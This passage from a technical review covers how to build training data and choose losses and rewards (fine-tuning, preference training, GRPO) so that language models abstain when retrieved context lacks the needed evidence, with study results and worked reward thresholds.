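Deleting the sentence marked as evidence doesn't guarantee that the question becomes unanswerable. For example, if a dataset developer deletes the deadline clause from a supplier contract and labels the example "abstain", the rest of the contract may still reveal the deadline.

- **The fact is stated twice.** A summary on the first page also says that buyers have ten working days to report a defect. The context is still sufficient, so the label is wrong.
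- **Another clause implies it.** The refund clause says that a buyer loses the right to a refund when the notice period ends, on the tenth working day after discovery. A careful reader can work out the deadline, and the label is wrong again.
- **The model remembers it.** The contract is a published standard form that the model saw in pre-training. The label is right under Parcalabescu's strict rule but wrong under the looser one of Joren and colleagues.

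In the first two cases, training penalises a model for reading correctly, which encourages over-abstention.

Atanasova and colleagues had people judge 3,000 deletions from the evidence for factual claims. In 2,225 cases, the remaining evidence was insufficient. In 692, the deleted text was irrelevant to the claim, and in 83, the remaining text repeated the deleted information. Repetition was more common when they deleted whole sentences (67 of 1,200 cases) than when they deleted phrases (16 of 1,800). They chose the cases based on whether three models agreed about them, so these aren't the rates someone building a dataset would get from deletions without this selection.

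Lei and Liu also found that in 63% to 78% of their development pairs, the model's answer stayed the same both when they deleted a key sentence and when they deleted an unrelated one. When they supplied the unanswerable context for MuSiQue questions that models had answered correctly, the models still gave the correct answer to 18% to 22% of them. This could be due to memory, a lucky guess or leftover evidence. Lei and Liu stress that annotated evidence supports an answer but isn't always necessary for it.

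Builders can reduce the role of memory by changing the facts. *KEEP-Bench* (2026) replaces names consistently in the question, the answer and every paragraph, so a model can't rely on what it remembers about a familiar person. New names wouldn't be enough for the standard contract, because a model could still remember the ten-day deadline. Changing the deadline to twenty days throughout before making the pair would help, because the right answer to the full version would then be "yes" and a model that answers "no" has probably relied on memory.

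### Checking whether a context is sufficient

The simplest check is to search the context for the answer's words. MuSiQue uses this search to find and remove every paragraph containing the missing link. In the contract, a search for "ten working days" would find the summary on the first page but not the refund clause, which says "the tenth working day". Searching for the final answer, "no", wouldn't help because that word could appear anywhere.

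An entailment model goes further than the word search by checking whether the context implies a given answer. Both methods must be given the answer, whereas Gemini rated Joren and colleagues' 115 cases without it. The table adds the entailment model and the two kinds of error, which are derived from Joren and colleagues' precision and recall figures.

| Check | Accuracy | Sufficient contexts it missed | "Sufficient" verdicts that were wrong |
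|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the answer's words | 80.9% | 24.2% | 13.0% |
| Entailment model | 82.6% | 27.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | 93.0% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

After a deletion, the harmful error is to judge a context insufficient when it still contains enough evidence to answer the question, because that context then enters the training set with the wrong label. Gemini's accuracy at judging sufficiency fell to 87.0% when its prompt had no worked example.

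A model rater can also disagree with annotated evidence. Gemini labelled 55.4% of a sample of MuSiQue's answerable questions as having insufficient context, although Trivedi and colleagues had included all the supporting paragraphs. Joren and colleagues cut the contexts to 6,000 tokens, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because allowing 10,000 made almost no difference. Perhaps the paragraphs leave some links unstated, or Gemini misses connections between them. One of MuSiQue's builders checked 50 answerable and unanswerable questions by hand and agreed with the dataset's labels on 45, which favours the dataset, though the sample is small.

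Developers can instead use several models to check each deletion, and keep only those that every model labels as leaving insufficient evidence. In a test by Atanasova and colleagues, human annotators agreed with 97.2% of the "insufficient" labels that all three models gave, but disagreed with 43.0% of the unanimous "sufficient" labels. The researchers selected their own training examples with this filter, which raised F1 on their test of missing evidence by up to 17.8 points. However, the filter also discards the gaps that models fail to detect, which are the examples they most need in training.

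Testing whether a model still answers correctly is a poor substitute for these checks. Models in Joren and colleagues' study correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context, helped by memory and lucky guesses.

Human judgement is the usual reference, and it can be affordable. Atanasova and colleagues paid 10 cents per judgement and collected three judgements for each of 3,000 cases, for a total of about $900. Agreement between annotators was high, at 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the qualifying test, annotators struggled most with avoiding common knowledge. A model that answers from memory also relies on knowledge from outside the evidence.

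## Supervised fine-tuning to answer or abstain

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train on these examples. The developer gives the model a question and a context, then adjusts the model to make a target reply more probable. The target is the correct answer if the context is sufficient, and otherwise an abstention, usually a fixed sentence such as "Insufficient information."

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the whole target reply. It is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. If a share λ of the training examples call for abstention, the average loss is

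L = (1 − λ) · mean of [−log p(g | q, C⁺)] + λ · mean of [−log p(a | q, C⁰)].

Here q is the question, g the correct answer, a the abstention, C⁺ a sufficient context and C⁰ an insufficient one.

With λ = 0 the second term vanishes, and the model's behavior on insufficient contexts doesn't affect the loss. With λ = 1 the model can minimize the loss by always abstaining. Between these extremes, λ changes the best behavior only if the model can't tell the contexts apart. If it can, the loss is lowest when it always answers from C⁺ and always abstains on C⁰.

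Suppose instead that some contexts all look alike to the model, and it abstains on them with probability s. Its average loss on the abstain-or-answer choice is

−λ log s − (1 − λ) log(1 − s),

which is lowest at s = λ. The model then learns how common abstention is and applies that rate to all of them. With λ = 0.2 it gives abstention a probability of 20%, which leaves 80% for answers. On a yes/no question like the one about the supplier contract, either "yes" or "no" must then have at least 40%, so a model that outputs its most probable reply never abstains. If the 80% is spread over dozens of possible names, the abstention may be the most probable reply every time. A larger share of abstentions can therefore change how often a model abstains without improving its judgement.

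### An early experiment with replaced answers

Joren and colleagues tried this in 2024 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model. They took 2,000 examples from MuSiQue and, in a separate run, 2,000 from HotPotQA, and made three training mixes from each set:

- Mix 1 kept every original answer.
- Mix 2 replaced the answers of 400 examples, chosen at random, with "I don't know".
- Mix 3 also replaced 400 answers, but only where their automatic rater judged the context insufficient.

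They expected mixes 2 and 3 to make the model abstain more and give fewer wrong answers. The table shows results on 500 questions from each dataset, with context supplied.

| Training | MuSiQue: right | Abstained | Wrong | HotPotQA: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Mix 1 | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| Mix 2 | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
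| Mix 3 | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

All three mixes made the model abstain less than it had before training. The claim in the paper's introduction that fine-tuning can raise the abstention rate holds only in comparison with mix 1. Choosing the 400 examples by sufficiency hardly helped. On MuSiQue, mixes 2 and 3 differed by five questions out of 500.

The labels are a likely reason. The rater judged the context sufficient in only 44% of the 2,000 HotPotQA examples, so about 1,120 had insufficient context. Mix 3 changed the target to "I don't know" in 400 of those and kept an answer as the target in the other 720 or so. Even a model that could recognise every insufficient context would have learned to answer most of them. In mix 2, roughly 176 of the 400 answers replaced with "I don't know" would have belonged to examples with sufficient context, where the model should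 have learned to answer.

Training ran for only one or two passes over the data, and Joren and colleagues report that different checkpoints (saved versions of the model) gave very different results. They kept the checkpoint with the most correct answers, a rule that gives no credit for abstaining. They concluded that fine-tuning could probably be made to work but needed a more reliable method, so the experiment is better evidence about these mixes than about supervised training in general.

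Leaving the answering model unchanged worked better. A small statistical model combined the answering model's confidence with a rating of whether the context was sufficient, and the system abstained when the combined score fell below a threshold. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. A developer can move the threshold without retraining anything, but the system has to run a separate model to rate each context.

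### Regime Boundary Alignment

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, got far stronger results from the same kind of loss. They used each question three times:

- C⁺ contains the documents that support the answer, and the target is the answer.
- C± contains the same documents plus distractors, which are related to the question and may conflict with the answer. The target is still the answer.
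- C⁰ contains only the distractors, and the target is "Insufficient information."

C± stops the model from treating distractors, or disagreement between documents, as a reason to abstain. The loss for one question is

L = −log p(g | q, C⁺) − log p(g | q, C±) − 0.5 · log p(a | q, C⁰).

(Merlin-Arthur training also has a loss with three contexts.)

Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the weighted number of errors. An error occurs when the model assigns whichever of the two replies, g or a, is wrong at least as much probability as the target. The target's probability is then at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2. The weighted number of errors is therefore at most the total loss divided by log 2. This bound applies only to the contexts on which the loss is computed, not to new ones.

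The training set had 2,000 of these triplets, plus 147 difficult ones from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that mostly need a single fact. The test used 863 other questions from TriviaQA and three multi-hop datasets, each asked with and without its supporting documents. The main comparison was with conflict-focused training, which drops the third term of the loss, so the model gets no examples of abstention. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the four datasets. Results for the trained versions are medians of three runs with different random seeds.

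| Training | Right answers, sufficient context | Unsupported answers, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| None, with an instruction to abstain | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Conflict-focused (answers only) | 66.1% | 100% |
| Abstentions only | 0% | 0% |
| All three terms, but C⁰ taken from another question | 65.6% | 66.6% |
| Regime Boundary Alignment | 66.1% | 0% |

The second and third rows show the two extremes of λ. The fourth row has the same share of abstentions as the last row but pairs the question with unrelated documents. That model still answered 50% to 59% of the unsupported multi-hop questions and 99% of the unsupported TriviaQA questions, so it had evidently learned the topic shortcut that random passages encourage.

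The paper's abstract doesn't match its detailed results. The abstract reports that unsupported answers fell by more than sixty points on the three multi-hop datasets and from 100% to below 1% on retrieval misses from TriviaQA, where accuracy improved. In the detailed results, unsupported answers fell from 100% to 0% on all four datasets, and accuracy on TriviaQA dropped slightly, from 55.5% to 54.3%. The abstract also calls the TriviaQA misses held out. The test questions were new to the model, but it had trained on other TriviaQA questions.

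Li and colleagues' experiment differed from Joren and colleagues' in the consistency of the labels, the strength of the training (six passes with a learning rate ten times higher) and the test itself. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to Joren and colleagues' much worse results. The share of abstentions and the choice of model don't explain the gap. The abstention term in Li and colleagues' loss has a weight of 0.5 out of 2.5, which is the same 20%. They also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the model from the earlier experiment, and its unsupported answers fell from 100% to 0% with almost no change in accuracy.

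### What a near-zero rate shows

A model that always abstains also has a rate of zero, so over-abstention needs checking first. Li and colleagues don't report it separately, but their F1 score for abstention counts both over-abstention and failure to abstain. The lowest score in the three runs was 99.88%, which allows for about two mistakes in 1,726 contexts. Accuracy on sufficient contexts was 0.58 points lower than with conflict-focused training (95% interval for the change, −1.84 to 0.67). On these data, then, abstention training caused almost no over-abstention or loss of accuracy. A third of the model's answers from sufficient context still failed to match the answer key, a problem that abstention training doesn't address.

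However, the test contexts were built the same way as the training contexts, with either every supporting document present or none. A model can pass by checking whether the context contains any support for an answer, without working out whether it contains enough. Li and colleagues also tested contexts in which another type of retriever had missed the supporting documents, and the rate of unsupported answers stayed at 0.1%. This rules out a quirk of the first retriever as the explanation, but these contexts also lacked all the support.

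When they left one supporting document in the context and removed the rest, however, the trained model answered 83.1% of the questions instead of abstaining. On three sets of controlled examples where the evidence was insufficient in other ways, such as negation, it answered between 76.5% and 99.3%. The supplier contract without its deadline clause is also a partial miss, so a model with a near-perfect score on complete misses could easily reply that the notice is in time.

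Unsupported answers seem to result more from the training examples than from the loss. Sato and colleagues trained a model on a mix of contexts, including some with only part of the evidence, and it rarely gave unsupported answers. Developers who expect contexts with partial evidence should therefore include them in training and measure performance on them separately from contexts with no evidence.

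The score may also depend on the wording of the prompt, because Li and colleagues used the same prompt in training and testing. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed that instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. That model was trained with reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to supervised fine-tuning, but the same check is easy to run on a fine-tuned model.

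### Training the model to abstain when it doesn't know

Some methods choose the training target based on whether the model can answer from memory, regardless of any context. In R-tuning, developers ask the model questions without documents, then train it to reply "I don't know" to the ones it got wrong. A retriever complicates this because it may later supply the fact the model lacked.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, a paper at the AAAI conference in 2026, tested how such training interacts with retrieval. They used Qwen-2.5-7B and simple factual questions that a single document can usually answer. Besides R-tuning, they fine-tuned the model on the same questions with four kinds of context:

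- Irrelevant passages only. The target was the answer if the model already knew it, and "I don't know" otherwise.
- Supporting passages only, with the answer as the target.
- Supporting and irrelevant passages together, again with the answer as the target.
- A combination of the first and third sets.

In the test, each question came with ten passages. The last column of the table is the share of questions answered times the accuracy of those answers.

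| Training | Abstained, all ten irrelevant | Abstained, one supporting | Right answers, one supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 71.7% | 7.0% | 79.3% |
| Irrelevant passages only | 42.3% | 23.0% | 64.3% |
| Supporting passages only | 0% | 0% | 82.7% |
| Both together | 0% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Combined set | 6.0% | 0% | 82.7% |

Training only on irrelevant passages did the most damage. Those passages never helped answer the question, so the model could learn to ignore passages and rely only on its memory. It then abstained on 23% of questions even though one of the passages contained the answer. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that the training made models ignore a passage containing the answer and abstain when they couldn't answer from memory. Adding examples with supporting passages removed this over-abstention, but it also removed nearly all of the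 abstention on irrelevant passages.

Zhou and colleagues instead use "over-refusal" to mean abstaining on a question that the model could have answered from memory. With ten irrelevant passages, R-tuning raised the over-refusal rate from 35.5% to 67.8%. However, those abstentions are correct under Parcalabescu's strict rule. For the supplier contract, a training target based on memory makes little sense even under Joren and colleagues' looser rule, because the model could not have learned the deadline in pre-training.

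For systems that may answer from memory, Zhou and colleagues added a check after training. It measures how uncertain the model is without the passages and how much the passages change that uncertainty, and it allows abstention only if neither memory nor the passages seem to supply the answer. For the version trained on irrelevant passages, the check raised the share of acceptable replies (a right answer, or an abstention when the model didn't know) from 62.0% to 72.9% on questions with ten irrelevant passages.

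### Preference training

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of imitation. It raises the probability of the target reply, and other replies lose probability only because the total must be 1. Preference training gives the model two replies to the same prompt, a preferred one r⁺ and a rejected one r⁻, and widens the gap between them. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

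L = −log σ( β · [ log(p(r⁺)/p₀(r⁺)) − log(p(r⁻)/p₀(r⁻)) ] ).

Here p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the gap. If the rejected reply is an unsupported answer, such as "yes, the notice is in time", training pushes the model directly away from that answer, but only weakly once the gap is wide.

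Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, built a set of pairs for this purpose. Their method, Trust-Align, takes the rejected replies from mistakes that a model really made:

1. They collected about 10,000 questions and combined them with different sets of documents, which gave about 70,000 prompts.
2. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the source datasets and had it reply to these prompts. About 41,000 replies contained errors. In 13,067 the model answered without support, and in 8,786 it abstained although the documents supported an answer. Other errors were inaccurate claims and bad citations.
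3. They kept the more serious half, about 19,000, and paired each with a better reply. For insufficient documents this was a standard abstention. For the others, GPT-4 wrote an answer from the known facts, with citations.

The pairs discourage both unsupported answers and over-abstention. When Song and colleagues trained two models without the insufficient contexts, both answered every question, the same effect that leaving out such contexts has in ordinary fine-tuning.

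Preference training had a better overall score than supervised fine-tuning alone in 26 of 27 comparisons, which covered nine small models and three datasets. The overall score averages the correctness of the answers, the quality of the citations and the decision whether to answer. Preference training produced better citations in 25 comparisons, but it was better at deciding whether to answer in only 17 and worse in the other 10.

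Song and colleagues also report how many questions each model answered. This number and the score for the decision to answer or abstain together determine both error rates. The table gives these rates for Llama-3-8B on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, with five retrieved documents per question.

| Training | Unsupported answers (338 insufficient) | Over-abstention (610 answerable) |
|---|---|---|
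| Preference pairs, answerable questions only | 100% | 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49% | 20% |
| Preference training, all pairs | 35% | 32% |

Preference training mostly made this model more likely to abstain, cutting unsupported answers by 14 points but raising over-abstention by 12. Llama-2-7B changed similarly, with unsupported answers falling from 63% to 45% and over-abstention rising from 10% to 23%.

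These error rates are far above the near-zero rates of Li and colleagues, even though the insufficient documents here also support none of the facts in the reference answer. Some of the difference may come from the labels, which were assigned by an entailment model. It counted a question as answerable if the documents supported even one of the expected facts, so some of the over-abstentions may be reasonable. But the documents are also ordinary search results for ambiguous questions, and the gap suggests that low error rates on constructed retrieval failures may overstate how well a model will do with a real retriever.

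Preference training can also fail to teach abstention at all. Li and colleagues tested their version of Divide-Then-Align, which chooses preferences according to whether the answer is in the model's memory, the retrieved documents, both or neither. The trained model answered every question that lacked support and correctly answered only 33.7% of those that had it. This is weak evidence against Divide-Then-Align itself, because a method often does poorly when the developers of a rival run it. The method also prefers abstention only when memory and documents both fall short, so it was not designed for the strict rule that Li and colleagues used to score it.

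## Reinforcement learning rewards for abstaining

In supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the model learns from replies that the developer has chosen. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead scores replies that the model generates itself. How the developer sets this score, or reward, determines when abstaining scores higher than answering. A badly chosen reward can produce a model that never abstains, or one that abstains on every hard question.

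Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. One training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, often eight.
2. A program or a second model gives each reply a reward r.
3. Each reply gets an advantage A = (r − m) / s, where m is the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation.
4. An update makes the tokens of replies with a positive advantage more probable and those of replies with a negative advantage less probable. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the update maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a token gains nothing from changing by more than 20% in one step.

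Many versions also penalise the model for drifting far from its starting point.

Take the supplier contract without its deadline clause, where the answer key still says "no". Suppose the model writes four replies: "yes" twice, "no" once, and one abstention. Their advantages depend on the reward:

| Reply | 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 1 for abstaining, otherwise 0 |
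|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (twice) | −0.58 | −0.90 | −0.58 |
| "No" | +1.73 | +1.51 | −0.58 |
| Abstention | −0.58 | +0.30 | +1.73 |

With the first reward, GRPO discourages the abstention as strongly as the wrong answers and reinforces the lucky guess. With the second, it reinforces the abstention slightly and the guess five times as strongly. Only the third reward treats "no" as an unsupported answer, and the developer has to know that the context is insufficient to use it.

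GRPO compares each reply only with the other replies in its group, which are all sampled from the same prompt. If all of them are wrong and get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO can therefore reinforce abstention only in a model that already abstains sometimes, which is one reason to begin with an instruction to abstain or a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

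### Rewards that ignore the context

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs w, and an abstention earns a. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − w(1 − p) on average. That is more than a when

p > (a + w) / (1 + w).

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
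| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first two rows are both right-or-wrong rewards. Their threshold is zero, so guessing is worthwhile whenever the model has any chance of being right, as in the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. In the second row, penalising wrong answers does not encourage abstention because abstentions get the same penalty.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how a right-or-wrong reward affects abstention. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is older than GRPO and estimates the expected reward with a separate model instead of the group's average. Every prompt instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. All the training problems had answers, so that reply never received a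 reward.

The researchers then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, two mathematical and one factual. The trained models abstained on at most 9% of the questions in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, and on 16% in the other. According to the paper's abstract, training could reduce abstention by more than 80%. The researchers call this reduction the "hallucination tax".

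In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) changed only the reward. They compared the rewards in the second and third rows of the table, using GRPO on two open models and four question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The averages below are for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval. R-tuning trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
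|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | −17.8 |
| R-tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −8.7 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| GRPO, abstentions score 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, scoring abstentions at 0 reduced wrong answers by 28.9 points and right answers by 7.8 points, removing nearly four wrong answers for each right one lost. Wei and colleagues also found that during training, abstention became more common in groups that otherwise contained only wrong answers and less common in groups with at least one right answer, so the model was learning when to abstain as well as how often.

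The last column of the table is the paper's main measure, and the reward trains the model to maximise it. A model that always abstains scores 0. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four datasets, every trained model scored below that, between −7.7 and −0.6.

This reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so it suits a system that may answer from memory but fits the contract case poorly. A random guess on a yes/no question has a p of 0.5, exactly the threshold. If the model has learned in training that such contracts usually set short deadlines, "no" is more likely to be correct, and answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining even though the context doesn't support the answer. A larger penalty for wrong answers would raise the threshold, but the model would still receive the full reward for a correct answer from memory.

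### Rewards that depend on whether the context is sufficient

If the developer has labelled each context as sufficient or insufficient, the reward can use the label. The simplest such reward gives 1 for a correct answer from a sufficient context, 1 for abstaining on an insufficient one, and 0 otherwise. Let u be the model's estimate of the probability that the context is insufficient, and let p now be the model's chance of answering correctly if the context is sufficient.

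- Abstaining earns u on average.
- Answering earns (1 − u)p.

Abstaining pays when u > (1 − u)p, which rearranges to

u > p / (1 + p).

For an easy question with p near 1, the model should abstain once it thinks the context is more likely insufficient than sufficient. For a hard question with p = 0.3, it should abstain once the probability that the context is insufficient exceeds 0.3 / 1.3, or about 23%. A model that is 70% sure the context is sufficient should still abstain, because the expected reward is 0.3 for abstaining and only 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for answering. The reward therefore encourages the model to abstain too often on hard questions.

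Now add a penalty of 1 for abstaining on a sufficient context. Abstaining earns u − (1 − u), and it pays when

u > (1 + p) / (2 + p).

With p = 0.3, the threshold is 1.3 / 2.3, or about 57%. It also depends much less on difficulty, ranging only from 50% when the model has no chance of answering correctly (p = 0) to 67% when it is certain to (p = 1). For a penalty of size c, the threshold is (c + p) / (1 + c + p), so a developer can choose c according to which error does more harm. With an easy question and c = 1, the best policy is to answer even when the context is 60% likely to be insufficient, which may be too risky for legal work.

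These formulas describe the policy with the highest average reward. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives some prompts more weight than others, so a trained model should follow the thresholds only roughly.

Shi and colleagues used the version without a penalty to restore the abstention that ordinary training had removed. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make maths problems unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact or making a condition vague, and replaced 10% of the training problems with these versions. In a manual review, about 87% of the changes had worked. The table shows abstention on their own test set of 246 human-verified unanswerable problems.

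| Model | Abstained after ordinary training | Abstained after training with 10% unanswerable | Largest accuracy loss on five answerable sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 7 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 10 points |

The mixture worked for the three larger models but failed for the smallest, and the abstract does not mention this failure. The smallest model may have abstained too rarely during training for the reward to have any effect.

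The accuracy losses partly fit the formula. The two 7B Qwen models had relative accuracy losses of at most 6% on the two easier sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, and 8 to 17% on the three harder sets. Over-abstention on hard questions would produce this pattern, but so would a rise in wrong answers. One of the harder sets also has only 40 problems, so its result is imprecise.

### Testing the penalty and rewarding an explanation

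Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) varied the penalty directly in *Abstain-R1* and also wanted the model to name what was missing. One example gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A useful abstention points out that y is undefined. If the model instead identifies x as the problem, it is right to abstain but gives the wrong reason.

They started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and trained it in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples, with reasoning and replies written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3. The second was GRPO on the maths problems of Shi and colleagues, about 30% of them unanswerable. Besides a point for following the format, the rewards were:

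- On an answerable question, 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining.
- On an unanswerable question, 0.3 for abstaining, plus 0.7 if a small verifier model judged that the explanation matched a reference explanation.

The split reward changes the threshold again. Let v be the model's chance of giving an acceptable explanation when the question is unanswerable. Abstaining on such a question then earns b = 0.3 + 0.7v on average, and abstaining is the better choice when u > (1 + p) / (1 + p + b). With p = 0.3, a model that can always explain the gap should abstain when the probability that the question is unanswerable is above 57%, as before, but a model that can never explain it should abstain only above 81%. In the contract case, a model that detects a gap but can't identify it would therefore have more reason to guess than one that identifies the missing deadline.

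The test has about 2,900 questions, drawn from parts of AbstentionBench and the test problems of Shi and colleagues. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged the explanations.

| Version | Right, answerable | Over-abstention | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Both stages, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
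| Both stages, penalty 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Both stages, penalty 1 (final model) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| GRPO only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Raising the penalty from zero to 0.5 lowered abstention on both kinds of question, as the formula predicts. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered over-abstention a little further, but correct abstention rose by four points, when a higher threshold should have lowered it. Differences between training runs could explain a change of that size.

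Subtracting over-abstention from correct abstention gives a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions. The difference is 46 points without a penalty, 41 with a penalty of 0.5 and 48 with a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore mostly changed how often the model abstained and had little effect on its ability to distinguish the questions. Training did improve that ability, since the original model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones.

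The model trained with GRPO alone separated the questions by 53 points, slightly more than the final model, but it rarely identified what was missing. Most of the final model's ability to explain what is missing seems to come from the supervised stage. When Liang and colleagues kept both stages and removed only the reward for explanations, the share of correct explanations fell from 55.1% to 50.2%.

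The paper concludes that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, so learning to abstain left accuracy about ten points lower than it could have been with the same data.

Liang and colleagues also tried replacing GRPO with more imitation, fine-tuning the model on DeepSeek-V3's reasoning for the GRPO problems as well. That version abstained on 78.4% of the unanswerable questions and 24.1% of the answerable ones, a wider gap between the two rates than the final model's. But its accuracy on answerable questions was 47.1%, ten points lower than the final model's. The advantages of reinforcement learning here were better accuracy on answerable problems and no need for a stronger model to write the reasoning.

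### GRACE: a staged reward for retrieved documents

The last two studies mostly used maths problems. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on retrieved passages, which is closer to the contract case. It used HotpotQA, the multi-hop dataset, and QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, both of which mark the supporting evidence.

For each question they collected five passages with each of five retrievers: one that always finds the evidence, a keyword search, a search by similarity of meaning, the same search with a second model to rerank the results, and a random one. They then split each retriever's results in half at random. In one half they made sure the supporting passages were present, swapping them in for the lowest-ranked passages where necessary. In the other half they replaced any supporting passages with distractors. Both halves kept the same number of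 passages. Because each retriever had its own random split, the same question could appear both with and without its evidence.

The model must first declare whether the evidence is sufficient. If it says yes, it quotes the evidence and answers. If it says no, it may still offer an answer from memory, marked as such. The reward comes in stages:

1. A reply in the right format earns 0.5. Any other reply earns 0, and scoring stops.
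2. The right declaration earns another 1. After a wrong one, scoring stops.
3. On a sufficient context, the reply earns more according to how closely its quotation and its answer match the references in wording.

In GRACE, an answer from memory does not change the reward, so "abstention" includes a disclaimer followed by a guess. This is weaker than the abstention Parcalabescu asks for.

Let k be the expected reward from the third stage. Answering has an expected reward of 0.5 + (1 − u)(1 + k) and abstaining has one of 0.5 + u, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when u > (1 + k) / (2 + k). This threshold has the same form as the one with a penalty of 1. Giving every answer on a sufficient context an extra point lowers the reward for abstaining by one point relative to answering, as a penalty would, and GRPO uses only such differences within a group.

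Zhao and colleagues trained with a variant of GRPO and tested with three passages per question. They counted a test question as answerable if the retriever had found the evidence. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results as judged by another language model. ARENA is an earlier reinforcement learning method whose reward does not account for missing evidence.

| Training | QASPER: right, sufficient | QASPER: abstained, insufficient | HotpotQA: right, sufficient | HotpotQA: abstained, insufficient |
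|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, three examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, same contexts | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

ARENA roughly halved abstention on QASPER, so the hallucination tax also seems to apply to questions about documents. GRACE raised abstention by 33 points on QASPER, where correct answers fell by 4.6 points, but by only 5 points on HotpotQA. The paper highlights a much larger gain on HotpotQA: with sufficient context, the share of answers matching the reference word for word rose from 17.6% to 65.2%. Most of that gain must come from phrasing, since the share judged correct rose by just two points.

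GRACE's results are less favourable with Llama 3.1 8B. On HotpotQA, it abstained on 44.6% of the insufficient contexts and answered 88.9% of the others correctly. Supervised fine-tuning abstained on 50.5% and answered 87.5% of the others correctly. The untrained model abstained on 89.2% but answered only 27.4% of the others correctly. The comparison with GRACE is also a little unfair to fine-tuning in general, because the fine-tuned models learned from fixed templates without any reasoning.

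Using several retrievers probably helped. A version of Qwen3-4B trained on one retriever's results handled 78.4% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 81.2% for the full method. Balancing the sufficient and insufficient contexts made no clear difference with the retriever used in training (82.0% without balancing), but it raised the score from 80.6% to 83.6% with one not used in training. These are single runs on 500 questions, so a three-point difference is about 15 questions.

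### Judge-Then-Solve

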